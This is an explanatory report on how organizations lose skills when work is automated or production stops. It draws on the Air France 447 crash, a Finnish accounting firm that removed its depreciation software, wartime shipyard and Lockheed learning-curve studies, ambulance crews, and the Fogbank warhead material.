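In June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed sensors had begun to give faulty readings, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand. The failure was similar to the one that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

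The official French investigation named several causes. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes one contributing factor from the investigation's report: "The absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling." The investigators also found that ice crystals had probably blocked the sensors, that the cockpit had no clear display showing that the speed readings disagreed, and that the surprised pilots had coordinated poorly. Better manual flying might well have saved the aircraft, but so might better sensors or a clearer display.

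According to the investigators, the crew had never been taught to fly the aircraft by hand at cruising altitude. In this respect the crash was a case of never-skilling, although writers on automation often cite it as an example of skill degradation. The autopilot normally does all the flying at that altitude, so a pilot could have a full career without learning how the aircraft handles there. More practice at hand-flown landings would not have taught the crew this skill.

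### Rules that force pilots to practise

Under the best-known rule, an airline pilot in the United States or Europe needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to keep flying passengers, and can make up any shortfall in a simulator. The rule does not require the pilot to fly the landings on raw data. Casner and colleagues note that, for private flying without passengers, US rules let a pilot fly in good visibility after a gap of almost two years, but allow a gap of only six months for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding.

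Airline pilots also have to pass regular checks, and *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) sets out the requirements as of the end of 2025. US airline pilots take proficiency checks every year, partly in a simulator, and European pilots must pass one every 12 months to keep their rating on an aircraft type. Since 2019, both have also had compulsory training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control, which addresses part of what the Air France crew lacked. But no rule requires manual practice more often than the yearly check, which usually includes only a short stretch of hand flying within a longer exercise that is mostly about managing the automation.

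Beyond that, regulators have only given advice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, warned in 2013 that continuous use of the autopilot does not maintain manual flying skills. In 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot on ordinary flights whenever it is safe. The European regulator had issued similar advice in 2013. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* presents the FAA's approach as a model for surgeons who work with AI.

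The European simulator studies are a fair test of whether the binding rules are enough, although they were not designed for that purpose. The average long-haul first officer made 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, which is more than twice the legal minimum. The average long-haul captain made about ten in 90 days. All the pilots in the smaller study also had four simulator sessions a year. They comfortably met the rules, yet about a quarter of the captains flew outside the licensing limits. Their recent simulator sessions had concentrated more on command decisions than on hand flying, so the content of the practice may matter as much as the amount.

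Two older military studies in Gawron's review also suggest that a token amount of practice does little. In 1967 Caines and Dainoff compared pilots who flew as their regular duty with pilots who flew only to stay proficient. Those who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to landing, and those who had been on this arrangement for two years or more were worse than those who had not. In 1973 Wright surveyed US Army aviators and concluded that excusing people from flying altogether, then giving them refresher training before they returned, would cost less and produce better pilots. This is an argument against paying for a small amount of practice every year if an organization will have time to prepare. It doesn't apply to airlines, because their pilots may need the skill on any flight.

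More recent evidence on whether the rules work is thin. Leonidov counted 73 cases of loss of control in commercial jets between 2010 and 2024, and found that reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. These categories could include a well-practised pilot who was confused, and the count does not separate airlines that require more practice from those that require less. He proposes a programme of regular manual exercises based on published research, a mathematical model and informal talks with instructors, but he did not test it on pilots.

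Leonidov's model also relies on a rate of decline that Casner's study did not measure. Leonidov assumes that skill declines exponentially and that a pilot should stay above 80 percent of full proficiency, and he credits the study with finding a 30 percent decline in mental skills over four months. At that rate, a pilot would fall below the threshold in about two and a half months, so yearly checks would be far too rare. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, in the middle of a normal working year. The four-month interval comes from Mengelkoch's students, who had barely learned to fly. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly experienced airline pilots lose the ability to navigate or diagnose a fault, which a regulator would need to know to decide how often to check them.

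The reassuring results about hand flying also may not last. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings hold only for pilots who mastered the basic skills before they began to rely on automation, as all 16 of theirs had. According to the 2014 study by Haslbeck's group, the industry wants to reduce the compulsory hours of manual training with each new type of aircraft. Pilots trained that way would have less skill to retain, and their refresher training might take much longer than an hour and a half.

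## An accounting firm that removed its software

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm removed the software that had handled one of its harder tasks for seven years, and its accountants had to do the work themselves. This case is closer to the situation in the argument than those of the Navy and the airlines, which kept their machines running while people practised. However, the firm's managers wanted fewer computer systems, and the return to manual work was a side effect they had not prepared for.

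Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the firm AccComp to protect its identity, and they changed the names of its software and staff. AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units kept the books for outside clients, including energy companies with complicated accounts. In November 2016 the researchers were asking the unit's accountants about automation in general when three accountants mentioned struggling with a task the software used to do. The researchers made this the subject of their study, and by 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people.

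### Why book and tax depreciation differ

The task was accounting for fixed assets, which a company uses for years. The company spreads an asset's price over several years instead of counting it all as an expense in the year of purchase. The part it counts each year is called depreciation.

Finnish companies calculate depreciation twice. In their books, they commonly write off an equal amount each year. For tax, the law caps the yearly deduction for machinery and equipment at 25 percent of their remaining value, according to the accounting firm PwC. The tax method therefore allows larger deductions at first and smaller ones later. The table uses as an example a hypothetical €256,000 machine that the company writes off over eight years.

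| Year | Depreciation in the books | Maximum tax depreciation | Change in the difference | Accumulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €32,000 | €64,000 | +€32,000 | €32,000 |
| 2 | €32,000 | €48,000 | +€16,000 | €48,000 |
| 3 | €32,000 | €36,000 | +€4,000 | €52,000 |
| 4 | €32,000 | €27,000 | –€5,000 | €47,000 |
| 5 | €32,000 | €20,250 | –€11,750 | €35,250 |

According to Microsoft, which sells accounting software, Finnish tax law requires companies to calculate the accumulated difference and post it in the general ledger, their main record of accounts. Somebody therefore has to enter the change every year. If nobody did so in years two and three, the accounts would still show a difference of €32,000 instead of the correct €52,000. The longer this went on, the harder it would be to trace the error.

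By the seventh year, the company would have written off about €2,200 more in its books than tax law had allowed so far. The Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation* describes such an excess as "put on a shelf", and the company can deduct it in a later year. Until then, the company has to report it by asset group and tax year on the agency's Form 12A, *Specification of Unused Tax Depreciation* (2026). Most of the other figures go on the agency's Form 62, *Itemization of Reserves, Revaluations, and Depreciation of Fixed Assets* (2026), which has separate sections for six classes of asset. The rates differ between them. For example, a factory building depreciates at 7 percent and an office building at 4 percent.

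The arithmetic is simple for one machine, but a client may own many assets and buy, sell or scrap some every year. The rules change often, and official guidance offers little practical help in deciding which figure belongs where, so accountants learn mainly by working through cases. They are also legally responsible for the results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that misconduct in tax reporting can lead to extra tax for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

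### Seven years of reliance

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand, with some help from a module in the firm's general business software. That year the firm bought a specialized program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. The 2018 paper on the case dates the program's use from 2005. The dates here follow the 2023 paper, which gives 2008 and draws on more interviews.

The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences between the books and the tax accounts, and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. FAMSyst also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, which an accountant called Mary said she simply copied into her replies.

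AccComp took some precautions against losing the skill. It appointed a "key user", an accountant who attended outside training and then taught the others. FAMSyst could show how it had calculated a figure, although the accountants rarely looked. But AccComp only encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training, and it never tested what they knew. Another accountant, Amy, often stopped listening during the internal sessions because she expected the software to handle any new rules.

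All this time, the results gave nobody a reason to worry. The tax office had fewer questions than before, and the auditors did not complain. Sue, who had been at AccComp for 15 years, told the researchers that "there was no danger" because the software worked. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, similarly called the system "too perfect" in a way in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*. The skill loss stayed latent because every report that left the office was correct, and nobody could tell from the reports whether the accountants who sent them could have produced them alone.

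### What happened after the removal

In 2015 senior managers decided to run all the firm's accounting on a single system. The new system had no functions designed for fixed assets, and the managers did not realize how much of the work FAMSyst had been doing. The key user disliked the decision and soon left, taking most of AccComp's remaining expertise.

Before the switch, the accountants had asked for certain features in the new system. The planners did not act on some of these requests, and the accountants could not name other features they would need because they did not know everything FAMSyst did. Sue recalled that the planners had talked about leaving out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated depreciation differences.

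The accountants went back to calculating depreciation in Excel, and nobody allocated the differences. Some months later, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Sue said the staff noticed the missing allocations only after a year, but the 2018 paper reports that two years of them were missing. The first complaints may have arrived well before anybody understood the cause.

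One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, was surprised to find that her accountants didn't. She asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said the FAMSyst report.

AccComp had to call in consultants from the vendor whose software it had just dropped. The consultants traced the missing differences with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports, which according to one accountant saved the firm from sanctions. The vendor still had the knowledge AccComp lacked because its other customers paid it to follow every change in the law.

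Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a firm that has lost its own expertise gives its vendor more bargaining power. A firm facing questions from the tax agency is also in a poor position to negotiate, and the vendor has little reason to make leaving easy. In this case the vendor could do the work without its software, because its staff had built the program around the tax rules and understood them. The supplier of a system that had learned from past decisions might have nobody who could do the work by hand.

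### The feedback model

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of feedback loops. They adapted it from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which people treat a symptom with a quick remedy and neglect a slower one that would deal with the cause. For example, someone who drinks coffee to get through the day may put off getting enough sleep and come to depend on the coffee.

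At AccComp the burden was the fixed-asset work, and the model has two loops that lighten it. In the mindfulness loop, accountants respond to difficult work by paying attention to each step, keeping up with the law and checking the results. As their skill grows, the work becomes easier, but only after a delay. In the reliance loop, they hand the work to software and it becomes easier at once.

The individual skill-erosion loop begins with that reliance. Because the software works, accountants become complacent and assume that all is well without checking. They pay less attention to the work, and their skill declines. Doing the task by hand then becomes harder, which gives them another reason to rely on the software.

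The organizational skill-erosion loop involves the managers. Automation frees the accountants' time, and the firm gets more done with the same staff. Managers see good results and no reason to insist on training, so the accountants pay even less attention. John, the team leader who had introduced FAMSyst, said that nobody recognized the danger because everything went well as long as the software was in use.

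The interviews support most of these links, but the one from lost skill back to greater reliance is doubtful. While FAMSyst was running, the accountants did no manual work, so they could not notice that it had become harder, and they already relied on the software almost completely. After the removal, they pleaded with managers to automate the task again, but they might have done so even with their skills intact, since the work had been tedious before 2008 too.

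According to the model, the program's explanations could have helped the accountants follow what FAMSyst was doing, but in practice they mostly reassured people. Because people knew they could look up the reasoning behind any figure, they felt they didn't have to. An explanation feature may therefore do little to preserve skill unless managers make people use it.

The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't be used to predict how quickly skill declines or how much training would stop the decline. The researchers also built it from the same interviews it is meant to explain, so the case can't be used to test it. They later showed it to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it relevant and broadly clear. That is some reason to think the pattern occurs elsewhere, but people could recognize the pattern even if the diagram were wrong about its causes.

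### Relearning the work

The accountants first turned to an offline version of FAMSyst, which still held the records of longstanding clients. They could extract its figures into Excel and try to work out how the program had calculated them, which was enough for some of the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

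AccComp held workshops in which staff solved example cases, and it sent the accountants on courses run by the Chamber of Commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals as they learned, partly for training new employees. Carol also told them to solve problems among themselves and go to the team leader only as a last resort, so that the knowledge would no longer be limited to one or two people.

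By mid-2017, about two years after the removal, the accountants' skills were improving. Mary said the process had become clearer and she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. The old records gave learners correct answers to compare with their own, as GPS did for the crew of the Essex. They were less useful for kinds of cases that FAMSyst had never handled, or for rules that changed after 2015.

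The relearning also took a lot of working time. Sue had mainly done ordinary accounting before the removal, but afterwards she spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. John said it was perhaps "a good return to the roots", since people now had to understand the figures and could tell when one looked wrong. He also said profit margins in outsourced accounting were very thin and automation was "the way to go". Managers had at first resisted the accountants' pleas because they thought the accountants should have the skill themselves. Once the skill was returning, AccComp tried to automate the more repetitive steps within the new system, but still expected its accountants to understand the whole task.

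### Skill loss or a badly planned switch?

Some of these problems would have occurred even if the firm's accountants had forgotten nothing. Manual calculation takes longer than software, however skilled the person doing it. The key user left because of the decision to remove the software. The managers also made a planning mistake by dropping a function without finding out what it did. Neither paper mentions a period in which AccComp ran the old and new systems side by side, which might have exposed the missing allocations before any client saw them.

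But the vendor's consultants corrected the accounts in Excel. The accountants had Excel too, but did not know what to do with it. Anyone who had allocated depreciation differences by hand every year would have known that the task was necessary, and would probably have noticed when it stopped. The most serious error therefore seems to have required both the accountants' lack of skill and the planners' mistake. Skilled accountants would probably have caught that mistake. The planners could also have made up for the lack of skill, for example by hiring the consultants before the switch.

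Some of the firm's accountants had never learned the skill it lost. The 2018 paper describes an accountant who had not done fixed-asset work before FAMSyst and so had no manual skill to lose. She was evidently Amy, because the later paper attributes to Amy the same remark about not even knowing that the software did certain things. Sue and John had learned the work earlier. The researchers use "skill erosion" for both forgetting and failing to learn, which makes sense from the firm's point of view because nobody made the allocations in either case. But this means that during the two years of recovery some people were learning the work for the first time while others were relearning it, and the papers do not say how long each took.

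Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the years with FAMSyst. The researchers relied on people's memories, and the last interviews took place 12 years after the firm adopted the software. The evidence also comes from very few people. According to the 2018 paper, only three had worked with both systems, and according to the later paper, four had first-hand experience of skill erosion. Sue, Amy, Mary and John gave 12 of the 25 interviews.

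In the 2017 follow-up interviews, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee raised it. By 2020 their prepared questions assumed it had occurred, and one asked why FAMSyst had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases. The accountants also wanted their software back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was, although professionals are usually reluctant to admit that they can't do part of their job. The missing allocations are better evidence than anyone's description of their own skill because outsiders noticed the errors, but the researchers heard about them from AccComp's staff and did not interview the tax officials.

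The case does not show how often this happens. Penttinen told Athow that access to such failures is extremely hard to get because organizations are reluctant to share them. Firms that removed similar software without trouble are also missing from the evidence, since they would have had no loss of skill to report to a researcher.

AccComp is nonetheless a counterexample to the strong reading of the argument. Its accountants had lost much of the skill, its expert had left, and it still took the function back. It had to file correct tax reports, so it could not put off the relearning. Its managers also removed the software so readily because they did not know what the accountants had forgotten. Skill loss can deter managers from ending a delegation only if they know about it. If AccComp had tested its accountants in 2014, the managers might have prepared better for the switch or decided to keep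 FAMSyst.

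## Shipyards and aircraft lines: measuring how know-how fades

AccComp had no figures for how much skill its accountants lost each year. Makers of ships and aircraft can come closer to measuring such losses because they record the hours of labour that go into each ship or aircraft. If the hours rise after a slow period, lost know-how may be part of the reason. Economists have used these records to estimate how much know-how survives from one year to the next, and their estimates vary widely. The most extreme estimates, which range from almost none to almost all, both concern American shipyards in the Second World War.

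### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the more aeroplanes a factory built, the less labour each one took. Engineers came to speak of a "20 percent learning curve", meaning that labour per unit falls by 20 percent each time total output doubles. If the 10th aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the 20th takes 80,000 and the 40th takes 64,000. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard attributes these labour savings in aircraft production mainly to workers getting better at their tasks through repetition.

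Economists write the curve as

$$L = A E^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the labour needed for the next unit, $E$ is experience, $A$ is the labour needed when $E$ equals 1, and $b$ measures how quickly people learn. Doubling $E$ multiplies the labour by $2^{-b}$, so a 20 percent curve has a $b$ of about 0.32.

In the traditional version, $E$ is the total number of units produced so far. That total can never fall, so the predicted hours can never rise. An aircraft built 20 years ago by workers who have since retired counts as much as one finished last month. Benkard finds this hard to believe of Boeing, where few of the people who built 747s in the early 1970s could still have been working in the 1990s. But for decades researchers had little evidence about forgetting in real factories. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, knew of no published field studies of what happens during interruptions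 in production. He ran a laboratory experiment instead, because field data were hard to get and many other things affect a factory's costs.

### Adding forgetting

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) replaced the running total with a stock of experience that shrinks unless new production replenishes it:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here $E_t$ is the experience an organization has at the start of month $t$, $E_{t-1}$ is what it had a month earlier, and $q_{t-1}$ is the number of units it finished in between. The retention rate, $\delta$, lies between 0 and 1. If it equals 1, nothing fades and the formula reduces to the traditional learning curve. Nobody can observe $E$ directly, so researchers look for the values of $\delta$ and $b$ that best fit the recorded hours.

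The table compares two rates within the range of published estimates, 0.75 and 0.96, for a producer that stops completely. The labour columns assume a 20 percent learning curve and compare the first unit after the stop with the last one before it.

| Length of stop | Experience left at 0.75 | Labour per unit | Experience left at 0.96 | Labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 1.3 times | 88% | 1.04 times |
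| 6 months | 18% | 1.7 times | 78% | 1.08 times |
| 12 months | 3% | 3.0 times | 61% | 1.17 times |
| 24 months | 0.1% | 9.2 times | 38% | 1.37 times |

At a monthly retention rate of 0.75, half the experience is gone in 2.4 months. At 0.96, it takes 17 months. A loss of experience does not cause an equal loss of output. A year's stop at 0.96 destroys 39 percent of the experience, but the labour columns show that the next unit takes only 17 percent more labour.

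Costs can also rise when production slows without stopping. Suppose a plant with a monthly retention rate of 0.96 finishes two aircraft a month. Its experience eventually settles at the equivalent of 50 aircraft, where the 4 percent lost each month equals the two aircraft added. If output drops to one a month, experience gradually falls towards 25. With half the experience, each aircraft takes 25 percent more labour, even though the total number built has kept growing.

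### Two estimates from the same shipyards

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied their model to Liberty ships, the standardized cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the war, and found that experience faded quickly. Benkard puts the monthly retention rates from that study and a later one on service franchises between 0.75 and 0.85. He takes this to mean that 5 to 15 percent of experience remained after a year, although a monthly rate of 0.75 leaves only 3 percent. At these rates, a yard that closed for a year would have had to start again almost from nothing.

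Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built new data on the yards from primary sources in the National Archives. With these richer records, he could account for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building and try other forms of the learning curve. His estimated rates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate may well be zero.

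A change in the mix of ships a yard builds can look like forgetting. Late in the war, some yards switched from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ships and lost some of the savings from building the same vessel repeatedly. Hours per ship could rise after such a switch even if workers had forgotten nothing. A model that treats all ships alike can fit that increase only with a lower retention rate.

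The form of the learning curve matters for a similar reason. When output is steady, the forgetting model predicts that hours per unit will fall and then level off, since new experience eventually only replaces what is forgotten. But hours might also level off because there is little left to learn. A researcher who assumes that learning never runs out could mistake this for forgetting.

Thompson's work makes the Liberty ships poor evidence that organizations forget nearly everything within a year. Anyone who quotes the 0.75 rate for them should also quote his result.

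### The Lockheed TriStar

Benkard had data better suited to detecting forgetting. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and it gave him the direct labour hours for each one, though the records for the last 12 were incomplete. Forgetting is hard to detect when production is steady, as is common under military contracts, because slow learning produces nearly the same curve as faster learning with some forgetting. But Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year as it competed with the similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in a volatile market.

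For the first 112 aircraft, the hours per aircraft followed an ordinary learning curve, falling by about 30 percent with each doubling of output. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a peak with the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

Benkard's explanation is that the company lost experience while output was low. Aircraft makers typically lay workers off in a slump and often can't rehire them afterwards. Lockheed's contract with the machinists' union added to the disruption. When a better job opened up, an existing employee could claim it, leaving a vacancy for someone else to claim, so a single opening could affect as many as ten positions. In a layoff, senior workers could take junior workers' jobs. As a result, a worker with many years at Lockheed might still be new to his job.

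The timing fits this explanation better than some others. Hours per aircraft peaked when output had recovered and Lockheed was trying to build more aircraft with people who were new to their jobs. If the increase had come from keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours should have peaked when output was lowest. Benkard also tested whether a three-month strike in late 1977 or the extra labor needed to change the pace of production could account for the increase, and found that they could not. Adding a retention rate to the traditional curve explained about three-quarters of the variation that the curve had left unexplained.

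His preferred estimate of the rate is 0.96 a month, which leaves 61 percent after a year, as in the table. He considers even this rapid forgetting. He points out that a worker may spend up to four weeks on one assembly, so people rarely repeat some tasks. He adds that the union contract multiplied the effects of turnover.

### Changing the product

In 1978 Lockheed began producing a new version, the L-1011-500, with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo and galley layout. It built both versions in the same plants, and later on a single line with the same workers. Even so, Benkard estimates that experience building one version was only about 70 percent as useful for building the other. The first -500 therefore needed about 25 percent more labour than another standard TriStar would have. If Lockheed had gone on building equal numbers of each, every aircraft would have taken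 about 11 percent more labour than if it had built only one version.

Benkard regards 70 percent as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to an entirely different aircraft. The figure is less certain than the retention rate, and it reached 79 percent in his alternative calculations. But it suggests that experience can lose value when the work changes, even if nobody forgets or leaves. The benefits agency has this problem too, because the legislature has amended the rules twice since its caseworkers last decided a claim.

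The new version also affects the estimate of forgetting. When Benkard assumed that all experience carried over to it, the estimated monthly retention rate was 0.952, which would leave 55 percent of experience after a year instead of 61. The difference is small here, but it comes from the same kind of error as treating different ships as one product.

### Lost know-how or missing parts?

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that researchers have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the cost of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what could go wrong on a production line. Clement (2011) describes their evidence in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Minneapolis Federal Reserve.

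They first looked at costs on the MD-80 and L-1011 lines around the time of strikes. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. They next built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline that needs a spare part may demand that the factory take it from an unfinished plane. The model tracked actual costs closely, including a period when they rose as the company increased output. Forgetting again had a smaller role in a similar model of the L-1011, but they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

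The strikes are weak evidence against Benkard. Strikers usually come back to their old jobs, and supervisors keep the line going in the meantime, as Kleiner and colleagues themselves point out. Laid-off workers may never come back, so a company could recover quickly from a strike and still lose a lot of experience in a slump.

Parts shortages are a more serious problem for Benkard's estimate. A factory is likely to run short of parts when it tries to increase output quickly, which is also when Lockheed's hours peaked. This makes the effect of shortages hard to separate from the effect of lost know-how, especially since nobody has good data on the shortages. His rate of 0.96 may therefore include some delays that had nothing to do with what Lockheed's workers knew.

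Late parts and inexperienced workers both add to the cost of restarting a line, but they call for different precautions. A manager can store spare parts in case a supplier stops making them, but workers need training to keep their skills.

### Ambulance crews: people who forgot and people who left

Benkard could not tell how much of Lockheed's loss of know-how came from people forgetting rather than leaving. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two using records of which paramedic attended each ambulance call in Mississippi.

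David and Brachet used about 613,000 calls for injuries between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct each paramedic's experience. They measured performance on calls from 2001 onwards by the time from the first alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Ambulance services send the nearest available crew, so the most experienced paramedics should not systematically get the hardest cases. They checked this against the details of patients and accidents and found few differences, all very small.

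They treated each ambulance company's experience as a single stock and estimated a retention rate of 0.70 per quarter. At that rate, about 24% of the experience remains after a year. The equivalent monthly rate is about 0.89, between the figures for Lockheed and the early estimate for the Liberty ships.

They then gave separate retention rates to the experience of paramedics who stayed and paramedics who had left:

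- For those who stayed, 77 percent of earlier experience survived each quarter. The missing 23 percent is their estimate of skill decay.
- For those who had left, only 37 percent survived. The further loss of 40 percentage points is their estimate of the effect of turnover.

David and Brachet calculate that if a company replaces an average paramedic with a complete novice, turnover accounts for about 62 percent of the forgetting and skill decay for about 38 percent. This ratio is uncertain because it depends on what the analysis adjusts for. The figures come from the version with the most adjustments for the patient, the injury and the time of the call. In a simpler version that adjusts only for the area, the two effects are almost equal, though turnover still accounts for at least half of the forgetting.

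Earlier researchers, including Thompson, tried to account for turnover using the rates at which workers joined and left. David and Brachet argue that these rates are a poor substitute for individual records, because two companies may each lose one paramedic in a month, but one loses a veteran and the other a recent hire. When David and Brachet added hiring and departure rates to their own model, the estimates didn't change.

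The division matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. Flexible schedules may persuade paramedics to stay but can also leave them with longer gaps between calls, while strict schedules keep them in practice but may drive some away. The benefits agency lost 240 of its 300 original caseworkers in five years, so regular refresher exercises for those who remained would have solved only part of its problem.

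The paramedics forgot quickly, but this had only a modest effect on the time to hospital. David and Brachet found that 50 percent more experience was associated with a trip about 40 seconds shorter. By the same relationship, a paramedic left with a quarter of their former experience would take roughly two minutes longer. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call added about a second. Two minutes may matter to somebody who is bleeding badly, but the researchers could not study deaths because Mississippi did not systematically collect the hospital records they needed. Time to hospital also measures only speed, and a crew could be nearly as quick as before while making worse decisions.

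David and Brachet found little evidence that handling strokes, heart attacks and other medical calls made paramedics faster at injury calls, although some of the procedures are similar. If this finding also holds for other kinds of work, the agency shouldn't assume that handling appeals has kept its former caseworkers in practice at deciding new claims.

### From a production line to a machine's task

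All of these researchers inferred know-how from labour hours or the length of an ambulance trip, so anything else that affects those figures can distort the estimated retention rate. This problem led to both the changed estimate for the Liberty ships and the dispute over Lockheed's parts.

Most of the organizations had also slowed down rather than stopped. Lockheed delivered aircraft throughout the slump, and ambulance companies answered calls every week. The table's figures for a complete stop therefore extend the formula beyond most of the evidence behind it. A line that is running slowly still has some experienced people to teach the new ones, but after a long stop there may be none. The formula doesn't account for this, because each new unit adds the same amount of experience whether or not anyone is left to teach. It can describe an expensive restart, but it can't test the strong reading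 of the argument, which is that a restart is impossible.

The choice of industries may also exaggerate the problem. Benkard observed in 2000 that researchers had documented organizational forgetting only in aircraft production, shipbuilding and service franchises, where the work is labour-intensive and turnover is high. A business with stable staff or a largely automated process might retain much more of its know-how.

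No machine had taken over the work in any of these studies. The formula counts only units that people produce as experience, so an agency whose AI system decides every claim would gain none. After five years, it would keep 9 percent of its original stock of experience at Lockheed's retention rate, and less than 0.1 percent at the ambulance companies' rate. If forgetting is zero, as Thompson says it may be, and the same is true of claims work, the agency would keep all of it. These estimates vary too widely to be useful for planning.

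Benkard also thinks a company can probably influence its retention rate, for example by avoiding layoffs when there is too little work or by arranging to rehire the people it lets go. If so, the rates partly reflect how these employers treated their staff. Lockheed, whose rate was 0.96, had large swings in output and a contract that moved people from job to job. Another aircraft maker with the same technology might have had a higher one.

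## Fogbank: remaking a material after production stopped

The shipyard and aircraft studies could not test whether a restart is ever impossible, because most of those producers had only slowed production. In the early 1990s the United States completely stopped making a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, and dismantled the plant. By 2000 it needed the material again. The government had lost knowledge of how to make it but succeeded in doing so again, and much of the notorious delay had other causes. The case is a popular example of a modern state forgetting how to make something.

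### What remained in 2000

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The government closed the production line when it had no plans that required more. But after it ended underground nuclear tests in 1992, it began to refurbish its old warheads instead of replacing them with new designs. One was the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, began planning the W76 work in 2000 and found that it would need new Fogbank.

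The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The only plant still standing was a small pilot plant that had made test quantities. NNSA had therefore lost most of its ability to make Fogbank, including the people who could have trained newcomers.

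Unlike the managers at AccComp, NNSA knew it had lost expertise. It listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks in 2000, seven years before the first refurbished warhead was due.

### A sensible plan, carried out late

As precautions, NNSA planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant during construction, and to develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

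The new plant was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the schedule had no slack. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff, then disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because a different office oversaw the plant's construction.

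The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved its funding to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004, and the staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected quality, but they did less pilot work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. In a review of an earlier refurbishment programme, NNSA itself had warned that such confidence is often misplaced. It also dropped the substitute because computer models could not yet show that it would behave identically, and because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

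In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which gave the material priority at its laboratories and plants, but still finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year after its target date. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in the warheads it already had.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing the production problems and $23 million on the substitute, which it had revived in 2007. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, with its technicians in practice. The Washington Examiner article counts the $23 million separately, which makes the total look larger than it was. The overrun excludes what NNSA had always planned to spend on the new plant and the relearning, so $69 million is not the full cost of rebuilding the capacity.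 The overrun equals between 1 and 3 percent of the estimated cost of the whole W76 programme, depending on the year of the estimate.

### What the original makers had not known

In 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs warheads for NNSA, published its own account of the problem in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes it. Most of the original makers were unavailable, so NNSA's staff reconstructed the process from historical records. The result was purer than the original but did not work properly. The original had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and the staff had to change the process to restore it.

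The original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, so they had no reason to record or control it. Their process happened to produce it. NNSA kept few records, but better records of the same kind might not have helped. People write down the steps they believe are important, so even instructions that include everything their writers knew can omit something the result depends on.

The Fogbank case differs from those of AccComp's accountants and the agency's caseworkers, which involved tacit knowledge. A caseworker who recognizes a disputed dismissal from a vague phrase knows something, even if she can't explain it. Nobody at Y-12 knew about the impurity, so a retired worker could not have told the new team what was missing, though a veteran might have helped them find the problem sooner. The working process itself had preserved this part of the capacity, which was lost when production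 stopped.

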